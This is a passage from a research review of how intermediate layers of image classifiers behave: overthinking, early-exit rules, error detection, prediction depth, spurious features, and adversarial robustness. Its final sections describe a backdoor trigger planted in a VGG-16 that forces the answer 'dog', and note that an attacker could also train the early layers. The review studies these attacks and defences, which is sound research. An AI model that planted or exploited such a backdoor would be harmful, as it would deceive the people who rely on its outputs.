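Groups of five ResNet-34s and groups of five GoogLeNets gave similar gains of 4 to 5 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 13 points on the other two datasets. All these gains are relative to the averaged prediction, which is usually more accurate than a single network, so the gains over a single network would be larger.

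*Confident Multiple Choice Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2017) reports that one VGG-17 was wrong on 10.65% of CIFAR-10 test images, while five independent ones were all wrong on only 3.27%. If we arbitrarily call one of the five the "final" network, at least one of the other four was right on about 69% of its errors. That is more than the half that Kaya and colleagues found within one network, but it isn't evidence of overthinking, because the five networks are independent.

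The comparison is rough because one case has five predictions and the other has seven, and the training differed. Internal classifiers also share layers, so their errors should overlap more than those of separate networks. The near-identical gains are partly a coincidence, but gains of this size can clearly occur without later layers doing any harm.

The first classifier was right on roughly 300 images that the output got wrong, and all but 46 of these were also classified correctly by at least one other internal classifier. This suggests that the early correct answers are not just luck. But neighbouring classifiers use similar features, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between separate networks.

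Using the gain to compare networks can also be misleading. *Towards Anytime Classification in Early-Exit Architectures by Enforcing Conditional Monotonicity* (2023) points out that it can fall either because the final predictions improve or because fewer early predictions are right. The paper presents two ways to make the predictions of MSDNet, an image network designed for early exits, more stable from one exit to the next. Both greatly reduced measured overthinking, but mostly because the modified networks made fewer correct early predictions that could later be lost.

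### Stopping early without the answer key

A working system doesn't know the correct class, so it needs some other rule for stopping. Kaya and colleagues stop at the first classifier whose top probability exceeds a threshold. If none of the seven predictions passes, they use the most confident one. A higher threshold sends more images to the deeper layers. For the frozen VGG-16, the accuracies were:

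| Dataset | Full network | At most 50% of the computation | At most 75% | Best at any threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.1% | 92.8% | 93.2% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.9% | 68.9% | 72.5% | 72.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 58.6% | 44.2% | 58.5% | 60.4% |

Early exit saves a lot of computation on CIFAR-10 with almost no loss of accuracy, but halving the computation on Tiny ImageNet lowers accuracy by 14 points. Early exit also recovers few of the correct answers that early classifiers give and the final output gets wrong. On Tiny ImageNet, choosing a correct prediction whenever any of the seven is correct would raise accuracy by 16 points, while the best threshold raises it by 1.8. Over all twelve combinations of network and dataset, the best threshold changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +2.7 points.

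Kaya and colleagues also report that early exits can raise accuracy by up to 8%. This seems to refer to VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet after joint training, where accuracy rose by 4.8 points to 63.4%, a relative gain of 8%. Most of that gain did not come from the stopping rule, because the sixth classifier of the jointly trained network alone was right on 63.1% of images.

The rule recovers so few answers because correct early predictions tend to have low confidence when the final output is wrong. Their confidence averaged about 0.3, compared with about 0.6 for other correct predictions, so a threshold high enough to exclude bad guesses also excludes these correct ones.

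Later work has not changed this much. In *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (2024), early exit on a small MSDNet used about half of the layers and reached 71.8% accuracy, compared with 71.6% for the "Oracle" it was meant to approach. The paper attributes this small gain to destructive overthinking.

Several recent methods are designed to use a better signal than one classifier's confidence. *BEEM* (2025) treats the exits as experts and counts how often the prediction changes from one exit to the next. *SQUAD* (2026) runs several early-exit networks and stops when enough of them agree, because a single exit's confidence is often unreliable.

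The usual remedy for unreliable confidence is calibration, which adjusts the probabilities so that, for example, 70% of the predictions made with 70% confidence are right. In *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*, Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025) argue that this is not enough, because calibrated confidence estimates how likely an exit's own prediction is to be right, while the decision to stop should depend on whether a later exit would do better. In their extreme case, if every exit gave the true probability of every class for every input, all the exits would give identical outputs and only the earliest, which takes the least compute, would be worth keeping.

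The practical difference is largest for images that no exit classifies correctly, which Kubaty and colleagues call "futile". A well-calibrated network has low confidence on these images, so it runs them through every layer without improving accuracy. In the VGG-16 example, 25 in 100 images are futile. If they all left at the first classifier, the ideal amount of computation would fall from 57% of the full network's to about 35%, with no loss of accuracy. Kubaty and colleagues therefore correct each exit's confidence using both its own correctness and that of later exits, which gives better trade-offs between computation and accuracy than calibration does.

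We could also train the network together with its exits, but the results vary. Kaya and colleagues often gained accuracy this way. In *Towards an Optimal Control Foundation of Early Exits* (2026), a ResNet-110 reached 58.3% accuracy with an exit at each of its 54 blocks and 55.9% with an exit at every sixth block. The published figure for the same network without exits is 62.4%. One likely reason, given in *Confidence-gated training for efficient early-exit neural networks* (2025), is that the losses of different exits can call for conflicting changes to the shared layers.

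### Disagreement as a sign of error

Even if we can't tell which classifier is right, disagreement between them may warn us that the output is wrong. Kaya and colleagues measure it with a confusion score. For each internal classifier i, they add up the differences between its probabilities and the output's over all classes c:

D_i(x) = Σ_c |p_final,c(x) − p_i,c(x)|

The raw score is the sum of D_i over the six internal classifiers, where D_i is the sum of the absolute differences between classifier i's class probabilities and the output's. D_i is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 2 if they have no class in common. Suppose the output gives 0.9 to lion and 0.1 to zebra. A classifier that gives 0.6 to lion and 0.4 to zebra adds 0.6 to the raw score, and one that gives 0.1 to lion and 0.9 to zebra adds 1.6. The raw score is then normalized by subtracting the average score on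 the training images and dividing by the standard deviation.

For VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, the normalised confusion score averaged −0.29 when the final prediction was right and 0.71 when it was wrong. The output's confidence averaged 0.93 when the prediction was right and 0.71 when it was wrong, a smaller difference relative to its spread. Of the 4,135 errors, Kaya and colleagues found that 228 (5.5%) had a lower confusion score than the average correct prediction and 980 (24%) had higher confidence, so relying on confidence would miss more errors.

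This makes confusion look about four times better, but the comparison leaves out false alarms. One average may be a stricter threshold than the other, and a signal that flags far more correct predictions will also miss fewer errors. A fair test would set both thresholds to flag the same share of correct predictions. We also need to know whether confusion adds information beyond confidence, since both use the output's probabilities.

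Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, show why that second test matters. They looked for signs of error in the features just before the output and measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random error as more suspicious than a random correct prediction. One detector, used alone, improved by 5.6 points when they compared each image only with training images of its predicted class instead of the whole training set. When they combined the detector with the output's confidence, the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points, because the confidence already reflected most of what the detector had picked up.

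Shin and Kim found one signal that remains useful when combined with confidence. It measures how unusual an image's features are for its predicted class after the main directions of variation are removed. Adding it matched or improved on confidence alone in 382 of 385 comparisons on altered or unfamiliar images, with the largest gains where confidence worked worst. Shin and Kim used a single layer, so they didn't test whether disagreement between layers would also remain useful.

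Other work from 2026 suggests it might. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) reports that an image's path through the layers contains information missing from the final representation, useful both for classifying the image and for detecting that it is unlike the training data. *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) looks for errors on CIFAR-10 by treating the activations of successive layers as a signal. The clearest figures come from language models. In *Legible Failures* (2026), disagreement between an internal probe and the model's answer separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.95 in eight models.

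### Prediction depth

Overthinking depends on the first correct prediction, which may be correct only by chance. Prediction depth is a stricter measure. It is the earliest layer at which the intermediate classifier and all later ones agree with the network's output. Suppose the classifiers on the input and the next four layers predict cat, dog, cat, dog and dog, and the output is dog. If we count the input as layer 0, the prediction depth is 3. The "dog" at layer 1 doesn't count because the classifier at layer 2 predicts cat. We can measure prediction depth on a new image without knowing its true class.

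Baldock and colleagues introduced the measure with their k-NN probes. They trained a ResNet18, a VGG16 and a simple fully connected network on four datasets. For each combination they trained 250 models, each time leaving out a different random tenth of the images, so that every image was in the training set for some models and not for others. Average depth was lowest for Fashion-MNIST, followed by SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which is roughly how a person would rank their difficulty. Broadly the same images were deep in all three networks, and the match was closest between the two convolutional networks.

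Predictions that settle early are more likely to be right, but settling early is more closely linked to agreement between separately trained networks. For each image, Baldock and colleagues took the models that had not trained on it and measured the share that gave the most common prediction. Images with a low prediction depth always had a high share, and the lowest share at each depth fell linearly as depth increased. This held whether or not the most common prediction was correct. A retrained network would therefore probably repeat an early prediction, even a wrong one.

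The prediction depth in one ResNet18 predicted how well 24 others agreed on the same image. Measuring it could therefore save the compute needed to train many networks to see whether they agree.

Images with a low prediction depth also tend to be those whose predictions settled early in training. Baldock and colleagues tested this further by giving random labels to 40% of CIFAR-10. Early in training, VGG16 classified the mislabelled images by their original class, and only later learned the false labels. Likewise, in the trained network, early probes favoured the original class and later ones the false label. Here, later layers override a correct early prediction because training rewarded the network for giving the wrong answer. But these were training images with deliberately false labels, so this doesn't explain errors on new images.

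Images with a low prediction depth also lie further from the boundary between classes. Baldock and colleagues measured this margin by the gap between the two largest logits and by a gradient-based estimate of the smallest change to the image that would alter the prediction. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the logarithms of these two margins had correlations of −0.70 and −0.69 with prediction depth.

One experiment tested whether smaller margins lead to later predictions by training a network with a method that did not reward wider margins. The average gap between logits fell from 16 to 0.0002, and the classes formed clusters only in the last layers. However, the network told horses from deer with only 69.5% accuracy, compared with 87.6% after normal training, so the late clustering may simply reflect poor learning.

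Researchers still use prediction depth as a measure of difficulty. The tool in *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* shows it alongside the share of an image's neighbours with a different label and the disagreement among human annotators. Baldock and colleagues expected their results to hold beyond images, but left this for others to test.

Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) have since applied the same definition to tabular data in *When Does Depth Help?*. They studied TabPFN-3, a transformer that classifies new rows of a table by comparing them with labelled rows, on 272 datasets. They applied the model's own output stage at each of its 24 layers. By layer 9, 72.2% of predictions had settled on the final class for good. Another 15.8% left the final class and later returned to it, 5.3% reached it in the middle layers, 5.8% reached it late and 1.0% changed repeatedly.

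On average, the later layers still corrected more predictions than they spoiled. With a separate classifier fitted to each layer, accuracy on 72 of the datasets rose from 82.2% at layer 2 to 85.6% at the last layer. Rows that were hard to classify gained the most. As in the tunnel, the representation kept changing after a prediction had settled, especially near the output.

### Four kinds of example

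Baldock and colleagues averaged each image's prediction depth separately over the models that trained on it and the models that did not. Combining high and low values of the two averages gives four extreme kinds of example, which can be illustrated with the birds in CIFAR-10.

| | Low depth when trained on | High depth when trained on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low depth when left out | Easy: nearly always right (small garden birds) | Looks like a different class: nearly always wrong (birds in flight against a blue sky, taken for aeroplanes) |
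| High depth when left out | Ambiguous unless the label is given: often wrong (ostriches) | Ambiguous: the answer depends on the training run (unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird) |

Mislabelled images usually fall in the "looks like a different class" group, because the network's early layers classify them by what they show, and the network has difficulty matching them to their given labels.

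When images that are ambiguous without their labels are left out of training, early layers often place them in the correct class and later layers move them to a different class. Baldock and colleagues examined the 100 most extreme examples for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. The full network classified 25% of them correctly, while the k-NN probe at layer 4 classified 98% correctly.

The way the images were selected makes much of this result unsurprising, so it is weaker evidence for trusting the early layers than it appears. The final prediction on a training image is almost always its true class, so a low depth in training means the neighbours already vote for the true class in the early layers. A high depth when the image is left out of training means the votes and the output still disagree late in the network. Choosing images with both properties therefore mostly means choosing images where the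 early votes are right and the output is wrong.

We also can't select new images this way. Measuring an image's depth in training requires adding it to the training set with its true label, and an image that already has a label doesn't need a prediction. Without the label, we can measure only the image's depth when it is left out of training, which doesn't separate the ostriches from the fully ambiguous images, where the early layers are unconfident and often wrong. Even with perfect selection, the benefit would be small. Raising accuracy from 25% to 98% on 100 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would correct 73 of them, or about 0.15% of the total.

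## Do different layers carry different features?

To explain overthinking, Kaya and colleagues say that early layers pick up an object's overall shape and later layers pick up fine details. Image networks are usually described in almost the opposite way, with the first layers detecting edges and patches of colour, the next ones textures, and later ones parts of objects and then whole objects. On either account, an early classifier and the output rely on different features, so which is right more often could depend on the kind of image.

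### From edges to objects

The best-known evidence for the usual view, that later layers respond to more complex features, comes from Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They trained an eight-layer network on ImageNet and, for a random selection of channels, found the nine images that activated each channel most strongly. To see which part of an image activated the channel, they set every other activation in the layer to zero and ran the network's operations approximately in reverse, back to the pixels. Channels in layer 2 responded to corners and to edges combined with colours, and channels in layer 3 to textures such as mesh. Some channels in layer 4 responded to dogs' faces and birds' legs, and some in layer 5 to whole objects, such as keyboards or dogs in various poses.

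These pictures show only the strongest responses, so a channel that looks like a dog-face detector may respond weakly to many other things. The order also has exceptions. One channel in layer 5 responded to the grass in the background rather than the objects in front of it.

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) tested how general each layer's features are. They split ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two halves, A and B, and trained a network on A. They then copied its first few layers into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on B. If the copied features are general, the new network should be as accurate as one trained only on B, which classified 62.5% of images correctly. With one or two copied layers, it was almost as accurate. Accuracy fell slightly with three copied layers and more with four to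 seven.

Part of this drop occurs because neighbouring layers that had adapted to each other were separated, not because their features were specialised. As a control, Yosinski and colleagues copied layers from a network trained on B and trained new upper layers on B again. Accuracy still fell, especially with four or five copied layers, even though the copied features suited the task. The new upper layers couldn't relearn how to work with the copied ones. This effect caused most of the loss at layers 3 to 5, while specialisation caused most of it at layers 6 and 7.

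Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used artificial images that varied colour, shape and texture separately. They fitted linear probes for each feature to the upper layers of two networks. Even before training, the probes could read all three features well above chance, with colour the easiest, then shape, then texture. Training a network to classify one feature made that feature easier to read and the other two harder, but still possible. Texture came last here, although the usual account puts it before objects, so the order depends on the particular shapes and textures. The probes covered only upper layers, so they can't show where a feature first appears.

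When two features both predicted the label perfectly, the networks favoured the one that was easier to read before training. The other sometimes became harder to read than it had been in the untrained network. A small network with abstract inputs favoured an easy feature that matched the label 80% of the time over a harder one that matched it 90% of the time. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found a more extreme case with 250 predictive features, one simple and 249 complex. Accuracy fell to chance when the simple feature was scrambled, but did not fall when the complex ones were.

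### When the background misleads

An easy feature is a problem when it is spurious, meaning that it correlates with the class in the training data but doesn't define it. In the Waterbirds dataset of land birds and water birds, about 95% of the training images show the bird in its usual habitat, but in the test images each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a network is trained on and the data it is later applied to. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and fewer than 1% of the training images show blond men.

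A network can fail on such rare cases and still have high average accuracy. One that misclassified every blond man and no one else would score 99% on CelebA. Researchers therefore divide the test images into groups by class and spurious feature, such as blond men and blond women, and measure accuracy in each group. The lowest of these accuracies is called the worst-group accuracy, which would be 0% in this example.

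In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested whether earlier layers work better under distribution shift. They froze publicly available networks and fitted a linear probe to each layer. They report using nine datasets but list ten. Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiCelebA, a version of CelebA with several spurious features, have groups of unequal size. CMNIST has coloured digits whose colours stop matching the label. CIFAR-10C and CIFAR-100C add noise, blur and similar damage that, unlike adversarial examples, is not designed to fool a classifier. The other four are variants of ImageNet with unusual styles or hard photographs.

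They trained the probes on either the original training data or shifted data. For the three datasets with unequal groups, the shifted data was a sample with the same number of images from every group. Fitting a new output layer to the final features with such data is called last-layer retraining. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) had argued in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that this is enough to deal with spurious features. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent for the ResNets.

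| Dataset | Original network | Last layer, original data | Best earlier layer, original data | Last layer, balanced data | Best earlier layer, balanced data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 79.4 | 87.1 | 92.9 | 93.0 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 56.0 | 82.0 | 88.6 | 89.7 |
| MultiCelebA | below 20.8 | 20.8 | 46.0 | 76.4 | 79.6 |

Among probes trained only on the original data, the one on the best earlier layer beat the one on the last layer by 8 points on Waterbirds, 26 on CelebA and 25 on MultiCelebA. These gains are large for a method that leaves the network unchanged. The resulting accuracies are similar to those of Just Train Twice, which trains a second network with extra weight on the first one's errors and reaches 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA.

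The second and third columns show that refitting the last layer on the same features and training images helped by 4.5 points on Waterbirds and 9.1 on CelebA. Comparing an earlier layer with the original network would therefore exaggerate the benefit of moving to that layer. Uselis and Oh do not explain this improvement. One possible cause is the penalty on large weights, whose strength they tuned with shifted images.

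The balanced data makes a bigger difference than the choice of layer. It raised the last layer to 88.6% on CelebA, which is higher than any earlier layer reached with the original data and about one point below the best earlier layer with balanced data. So the final features still contain hair colour in a form that a linear probe can use, but a probe trained on the original data doesn't use it properly. Earlier layers matter more when balanced data is scarce. With at most 3% of the balanced data, their advantage over the last layer was 5.7 points on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CelebA and 27.0 on MultiCelebA.

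Uselis and Oh trained the probes on only the original data, but they chose the layer by testing the probes on shifted images. Without such images, we would probably choose the last layer, since it was nearly always the best on unshifted data. The best layer also varied between datasets, and even between CIFAR-10C and CIFAR-100C for the same kind of damage.

### How much of the gain comes from depth?

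On Waterbirds, hardly any of the gain comes from layers carrying different learned features. The ResNets have eight layers by the paper's count, and a probe on the seventh reached 86.7%, almost the full gain. The eighth layer learns nothing and only averages the seventh layer's features over the image grid. Probes on these two layers therefore use the same learned features, but the seventh-layer probe also has information about where each feature occurred. It could perhaps give more weight to the middle of the picture, where the bird usually is.

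CelebA, where the fifth layer reached 80.6%, is a better example of an earlier layer helping. For CIFAR-10C, Uselis and Oh checked whether earlier layers do better only because they have more features. They reduced every layer of a ResNet-18 to 512 features and trained the probes on shifted data. The probe on layer 6 still classified 74.6% of images correctly, compared with 69.9% for layer 8.

The gains were smaller elsewhere. With probes trained on undamaged images, the best earlier layer improved average accuracy on CIFAR-10C by 2 to 5 points, depending on the network. On the ImageNet variants, the gains ranged from 0.3 to 2 points. The smallest of these gains mean little, because the researchers chose the best layer using the same images they used to report its accuracy.

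Vision transformers benefited least. When the probes had plenty of shifted data, transformers gained 1.1 points on CMNIST and 1.3 on CIFAR-10C, but lost 0.2 on CIFAR-100C. ResNets gained 16.8, 6.3 and 1.6 points on the same datasets.

To explain why the last layer does worse, Uselis and Oh propose a sensitivity score. For one group, such as blond men, it is

s = |1 − d(train, test) / d(train, train)|

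where d is the average squared distance between the representations of two images, one from each of the named sets. If d is 10 between pairs of training images and 15 between a training image and a test image, the score is 0.5. A score of 0 means that test images lie as far from the training images as those lie from each other. Scores were highest for rare groups at the last layer and much lower at earlier layers. The researchers conclude that earlier layers are less sensitive to distribution shift.

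The score may reflect memorisation more than shift. It compares blond men with other blond men, and CelebA has about the same share of them in its training and test sets, so there may be no shift to detect. The gap more likely arises because the last layers have fitted the few training images of blond men individually, in a way that doesn't generalise to new ones. Uselis and Oh mention memorisation as a possible cause of the last layer's poor results.

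Memorisation would explain much of the CelebA row. If the final features already put the training images of blond men on the blond side, a probe can classify them correctly while relying mostly on gender, so further training would do little to change it. At an earlier layer that has not yet separated these images, the probe still makes errors on them, and it can reduce those errors by giving more weight to hair colour. The balanced data would help the last layer for a similar reason, since the network never trained on those images.

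Averaging over the grid probably also contributes to the jump in the score. Before averaging, differences in position keep even similar training images far apart, which makes d(train, train) larger and pulls the ratio towards 1.

### Early layers and easy features

Other experiments had the opposite result. In *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation*, Tiwari, Sivasubramanian and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 for a single pass through Waterbirds or CelebA, then fitted a linear probe to each layer. The probes on early layers misclassified nearly all images from the minority groups, such as birds in the wrong habitat. The probe on the last layer had a much lower error on these images. An early classifier would therefore have been less reliable than a late one on images with misleading backgrounds.

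The early probes were also confident in these errors. Tiwari and colleagues measure confidence by the margin between the two highest class probabilities. Among misclassified images, those from minority groups had larger margins than the rest, and the difference was greatest in the early layers. By contrast, Kaya and colleagues found that confidence was low for early predictions that were right when the output was wrong.

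An early error on its own is a poor sign that an image belongs to a minority group, since only 10% to 20% of the images flagged this way did. Some of the other errors may come from weak early features or from a probe that favours the more common class. Tiwari and colleagues therefore gave each misclassified image a weight that grew with its margin, and used the weights when training a small network to imitate a larger one. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.8% on Waterbirds and from 84.4% to 89.6% on CelebA. The earliest probes gave the biggest improvement. A follow-up, *Improving Group Fairness in Knowledge Distillation via Laplace Approximation of Early Exits* (2025), notes that the method depends on how accurate the margins are and tries a different estimate of uncertainty.

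In *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, Tiwari and Shenoy (2023) paired pictures so that a handwritten 0 always came with a car and a 1 always came with a truck. A network could learn the task from either half, but it used only the digit. Replacing the vehicle at random didn't affect its accuracy, while replacing the digit reduced it to chance. Probes could still partly decode the vehicle, the harder feature, from the earlier layers, but less well from the later layers, which suppressed it.

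Their "feature sieve" tries to prevent this by removing easy features from the early layers. An extra classifier first learns to predict the label from an early layer, without changing the network. The layers below it then train to make that classifier give every class the same probability, which erases the features it was using. On CelebA, accuracy on images that go against the usual link between gender and hair colour rose from 52.5% to 88.0%. With the digits and vehicles, accuracy on the vehicle alone rose only from 58.1% to 62.4%. Tiwari and Shenoy warn that simple features, spurious features and early features are not the same thing. In some datasets, a simple feature is the best one to use.

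### Which layers should cope best with a shift?

The two sets of results come from different depths and stages of training. The probes that failed on minority images were on the early layers of a network after one pass through the data. The probes that did well were on the second half of fully trained networks, at layers 5 to 7 of 8 for the datasets with unequal groups. A layer can help only if the network has already computed the feature that defines the class and has not yet suppressed it. We should expect very early layers to do badly when the background is easier to recognise than the object, and somewhat later layers to do well when the final ones have suppressed useful features or memorised rare images.

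Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, give the best support for this account. They trained networks on clean data, where the spurious feature was uninformative, and on skewed data, where it predicted the class. They also trained mixed networks, in which some blocks of layers learned from clean data and the others from skewed data. Suppose the clean network misclassifies 10% of clean test images and the skewed one 30%. If a network with clean early blocks and skewed later blocks misclassifies 18%, the skewed network's early blocks account for 12 of its 20 extra percentage points of error (30 − 18) by encoding the spurious feature. If a network with skewed early blocks and clean later blocks misclassifies 14%, the early blocks account for 4 points (14 − 10) by forgetting useful features.

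Across four architectures and three datasets, early layers contributed to the damage mostly by encoding spurious features, and later layers mostly by losing useful ones. No single block accounted for all the damage, and how it was spread across the layers varied a lot between datasets and architectures. A rule such as "use the layer two-thirds of the way up" is therefore unlikely to work in general.

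Two studies confirm that spurious features appear early. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that a simple difference in background brightness showed up more clearly at layer 6 of a network than at layer 12. *SpurAudio* (2026) compares accuracy on sounds with familiar and unfamiliar backgrounds. In one audio network, ResNet12, the gap was already 5 to 8 points after the first block and grew to about 10 points at the end. The early layers were less accurate overall, so their smaller gap doesn't make them a better choice. To choose a layer, we need to know its accuracy on unfamiliar backgrounds as well as the gap.

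In vision transformers, earlier layers seem to help more when the images are further from the training data. Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by layer, module by module*, conclude that this distance is the main reason probes get worse in the deeper layers. In a larger study, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran nearly 90,000 probe tests on 15 vision models and 18 datasets. Probing the best position in the network instead of the last layer's output helped more on datasets that were harder for the models (rank correlation 0.87). That is partly inevitable, because harder datasets leave more room for improvement, and the researchers picked the best position using test accuracy.

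In a more convincing controlled test, they trained probes on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and tested them on images with increasing amounts of noise, blur and other damage. As the damage worsened, the gain grew and the best position moved to earlier layers.

They also found that it matters where in a layer the probe reads, as well as which layer it reads. A transformer layer computes several intermediate results before its output, and probes can read any of them. Moving the probe to the feedforward activation inside the last layer recovered 42% of the possible gain on average. Choosing the best layer for each model and dataset, but always reading the layer's output, recovered only 32%.

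## Does an image altered to fool the output also fool the earlier layers?

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly on purpose so that a classifier gets it wrong, whereas noise and blur damage an image without regard to the network. Researchers limit the change to keep it hard for a person to see, and for small colour photographs the limit is usually 8/255. A digital image stores the brightness of red, green and blue at each pixel as a number from 0 to 255, so an attacker can move each number up or down by at most 8. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 such numbers, and the attacker can change all of them.

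Random changes of this size rarely matter. An attacker instead chooses the changes together so that their small effects on the output add up, and an ordinary network then misclassifies almost every image. *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.2% to 4.9% when the images were altered within the limit.

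### Attacking one layer at a time

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, took a ResNet152 pretrained on ImageNet, finetuned it on CIFAR-10, froze it and fitted a linear probe to each layer. They then altered 128 images within the 8/255 limit to make the output predict a wrong class of their choice. Most of the probes were nearly as accurate on the altered images as on the originals, and only those closest to the output failed. The probability of the false class also rose only in the last layers.

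When the output and an early probe differ on ordinary images, the output is usually right more often. On these altered images, the early probe is right more often, but only because the attacker chose the changes for their effect on the output. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also altered images to fool the probe at one of several other layers, from the first to the last. Accuracy at the attacked layer fell to zero each time, so early layers are no harder to fool when they are the target. Accuracy fell mostly at layers near the attacked one. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe three rough groups of layers (early, middle and late), and fooling one group does not generally fool the others.

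*NEO-KD* (2023), which proposes a defence for early-exit networks, gives figures for an MSDNet with seven exits on CIFAR-100. The researchers took images that all seven exits classified correctly and altered them to fool one exit. The table shows the percentage of these images that each exit then got wrong.

| Target of the attack | Errors at 1st exit | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
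| First exit | 82 | 29 | 21 | 18 | 15 | 13 | 13 |
| Fourth exit | 27 | 28 | 32 | 73 | 30 | 25 | 23 |
| Last exit | 16 | 15 | 16 | 18 | 21 | 36 | 80 |

The effect fades gradually with distance, without a clear division into three groups, and an attack on the last exit still fools the first one 16% of the time. Unlike the ResNet152, this network was trained jointly with its exits and was also trained on altered images with their correct labels (adversarial training). Both differences could affect the figures.

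The training method can also make an attack on one exit more likely to fool the others. When the researchers trained the earlier exits to copy the last one, a common way to improve early exits, an attack on the last exit fooled the sixth 53% of the time instead of 36%. Averaged over all exits other than the one attacked, the rate rose from 24% to 33%.

### How a correct layer can lead to a wrong output

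If altering an image changes the output, it must also change the representations at earlier layers, even where a probe gives the same answer for the original and altered images. If the two images had identical representations at layer 10, every later layer would compute the same numbers for both and the outputs would match.

The difference between the representations of an altered image and its original seems to start small and grow through the network. Almalik, Yaqub and Nandakumar (2022), in *Self-Ensembling Vision Transformer (SEViT) for Robust Medical Image Classification*, measured this distance in a vision transformer and found that it increased towards the final blocks. A linear probe responds only to changes along the directions it gives weight to. At an earlier layer, the alteration can lie mostly in other directions and barely affect the probe, and later layers can then amplify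 it until it changes the output. A probe that still predicts the true class therefore shows that the class is easy to read at that layer, but not that the attack left the layer unchanged.

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, had already seen this with k-NN probes that used the 75 nearest neighbours at every layer. An altered image's neighbours tended to come from the correct class in the first layers and increasingly from the wrong class deeper in the network. But even in the lower layers, they came from more classes than an ordinary image's neighbours did.

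The size of the effect varies between networks. Sun and colleagues used a simpler classifier, which picks the class whose average representation is closest to the image's. A vote among the classifiers on three blocks in the first half of the network was right on 46.1% of altered images for the ResNet-18 and 44.2% for a ResNet-20, compared with about 5% for each network's output. These accuracies are much lower than those of Fort and Lakshminarayanan's probes, which may be partly because comparing an image with class averages is cruder than fitting a linear probe. Sun and colleagues also chose the three blocks by their accuracy on altered images, which inflates the result a little.

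They conclude that ordinary networks have an inherent robustness that earlier work had missed. This conclusion is too strong, because they altered the images to fool only the output. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's experiment shows what happens when the middle layers are attacked.

### A hidden trigger

An attacker who controls the training can instead build a backdoor into the network. Kaya and colleagues studied a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 with a backdoor that made it answer "dog" whenever an image contained the trigger, a small white square in the bottom right corner. The network classified 92% of images correctly without the square. When the square was added, it predicted "dog" for 98% of them and was right on only 12%. About a tenth of CIFAR-10's images show dogs, which accounts for most of that 12%.

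Kaya and colleagues froze the network and fitted their six internal classifiers. On images with the square, accuracy was:

| Classifier | Share of triggered images classified correctly |
| --- | --- |
| 4th (60% of computation) | 87% |
| 5th (75%) | 76% |
| 6th (90%) | 38% |
| Final output | 12% |

This is much better evidence than the counts for ordinary images that later layers can override a correct answer, because on ordinary images the early classifiers may make different errors. The same network classifies nearly all of these images correctly without the square, so the square causes the errors. Almost all of the drop in accuracy occurs after the fourth classifier. The later layers override the correct answer because training rewarded it, as it did for the mislabelled images in Baldock and colleagues' experiment.

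Exiting early, at the first classifier with a confidence above 0.8, raised accuracy on triggered images from 12% to 84% and reduced the share classified as dogs from 98% to 17%. However, the attacker in this experiment had no reason to interfere with the early layers. An attacker who expected early exits could presumably train those layers to respond to the square too.

### Combining the layers' votes

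If most layers still classify an image correctly after an attack on the output, a vote among the layers should recover the correct class. Almalik and colleagues tried this with a vision transformer that sorted retina photographs into healthy and diseased. They trained a small four-layer classifier after each block, then took a majority vote among the first five of these classifiers and the output. On images altered by at most 0.03 of the brightness range (just under 8/255) to fool the output, the vote was right 78% of the time, while the output was never right. On unaltered images, the vote lowered accuracy from 97.6% to 85.6%. In these tests, the attacker knew everything about the transformer but did not know that the extra classifiers existed.

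Papernot and McDaniel's earlier system chose the class with the most support among an image's neighbours at all layers. Its success depended heavily on the method of attack. On MNIST's handwritten digits, an attack that looks for the smallest change that fools the network reduced the network's accuracy to 0.7%, and voting across the layers raised it to 94.4%. Another attack, which allowed changes of up to a quarter of the brightness range, also reduced accuracy to 0.7%, but voting raised it only to 16.8%. The pattern was similar for house numbers and traffic signs.

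Papernot and McDaniel also considered an attacker who knew about the vote. They altered images so that the first layer's representation resembled that of an image from another class, expecting the later layers' representations to do the same. This fooled the system on 19.6% of digits, and many of the images that fooled it had become ambiguous to people.

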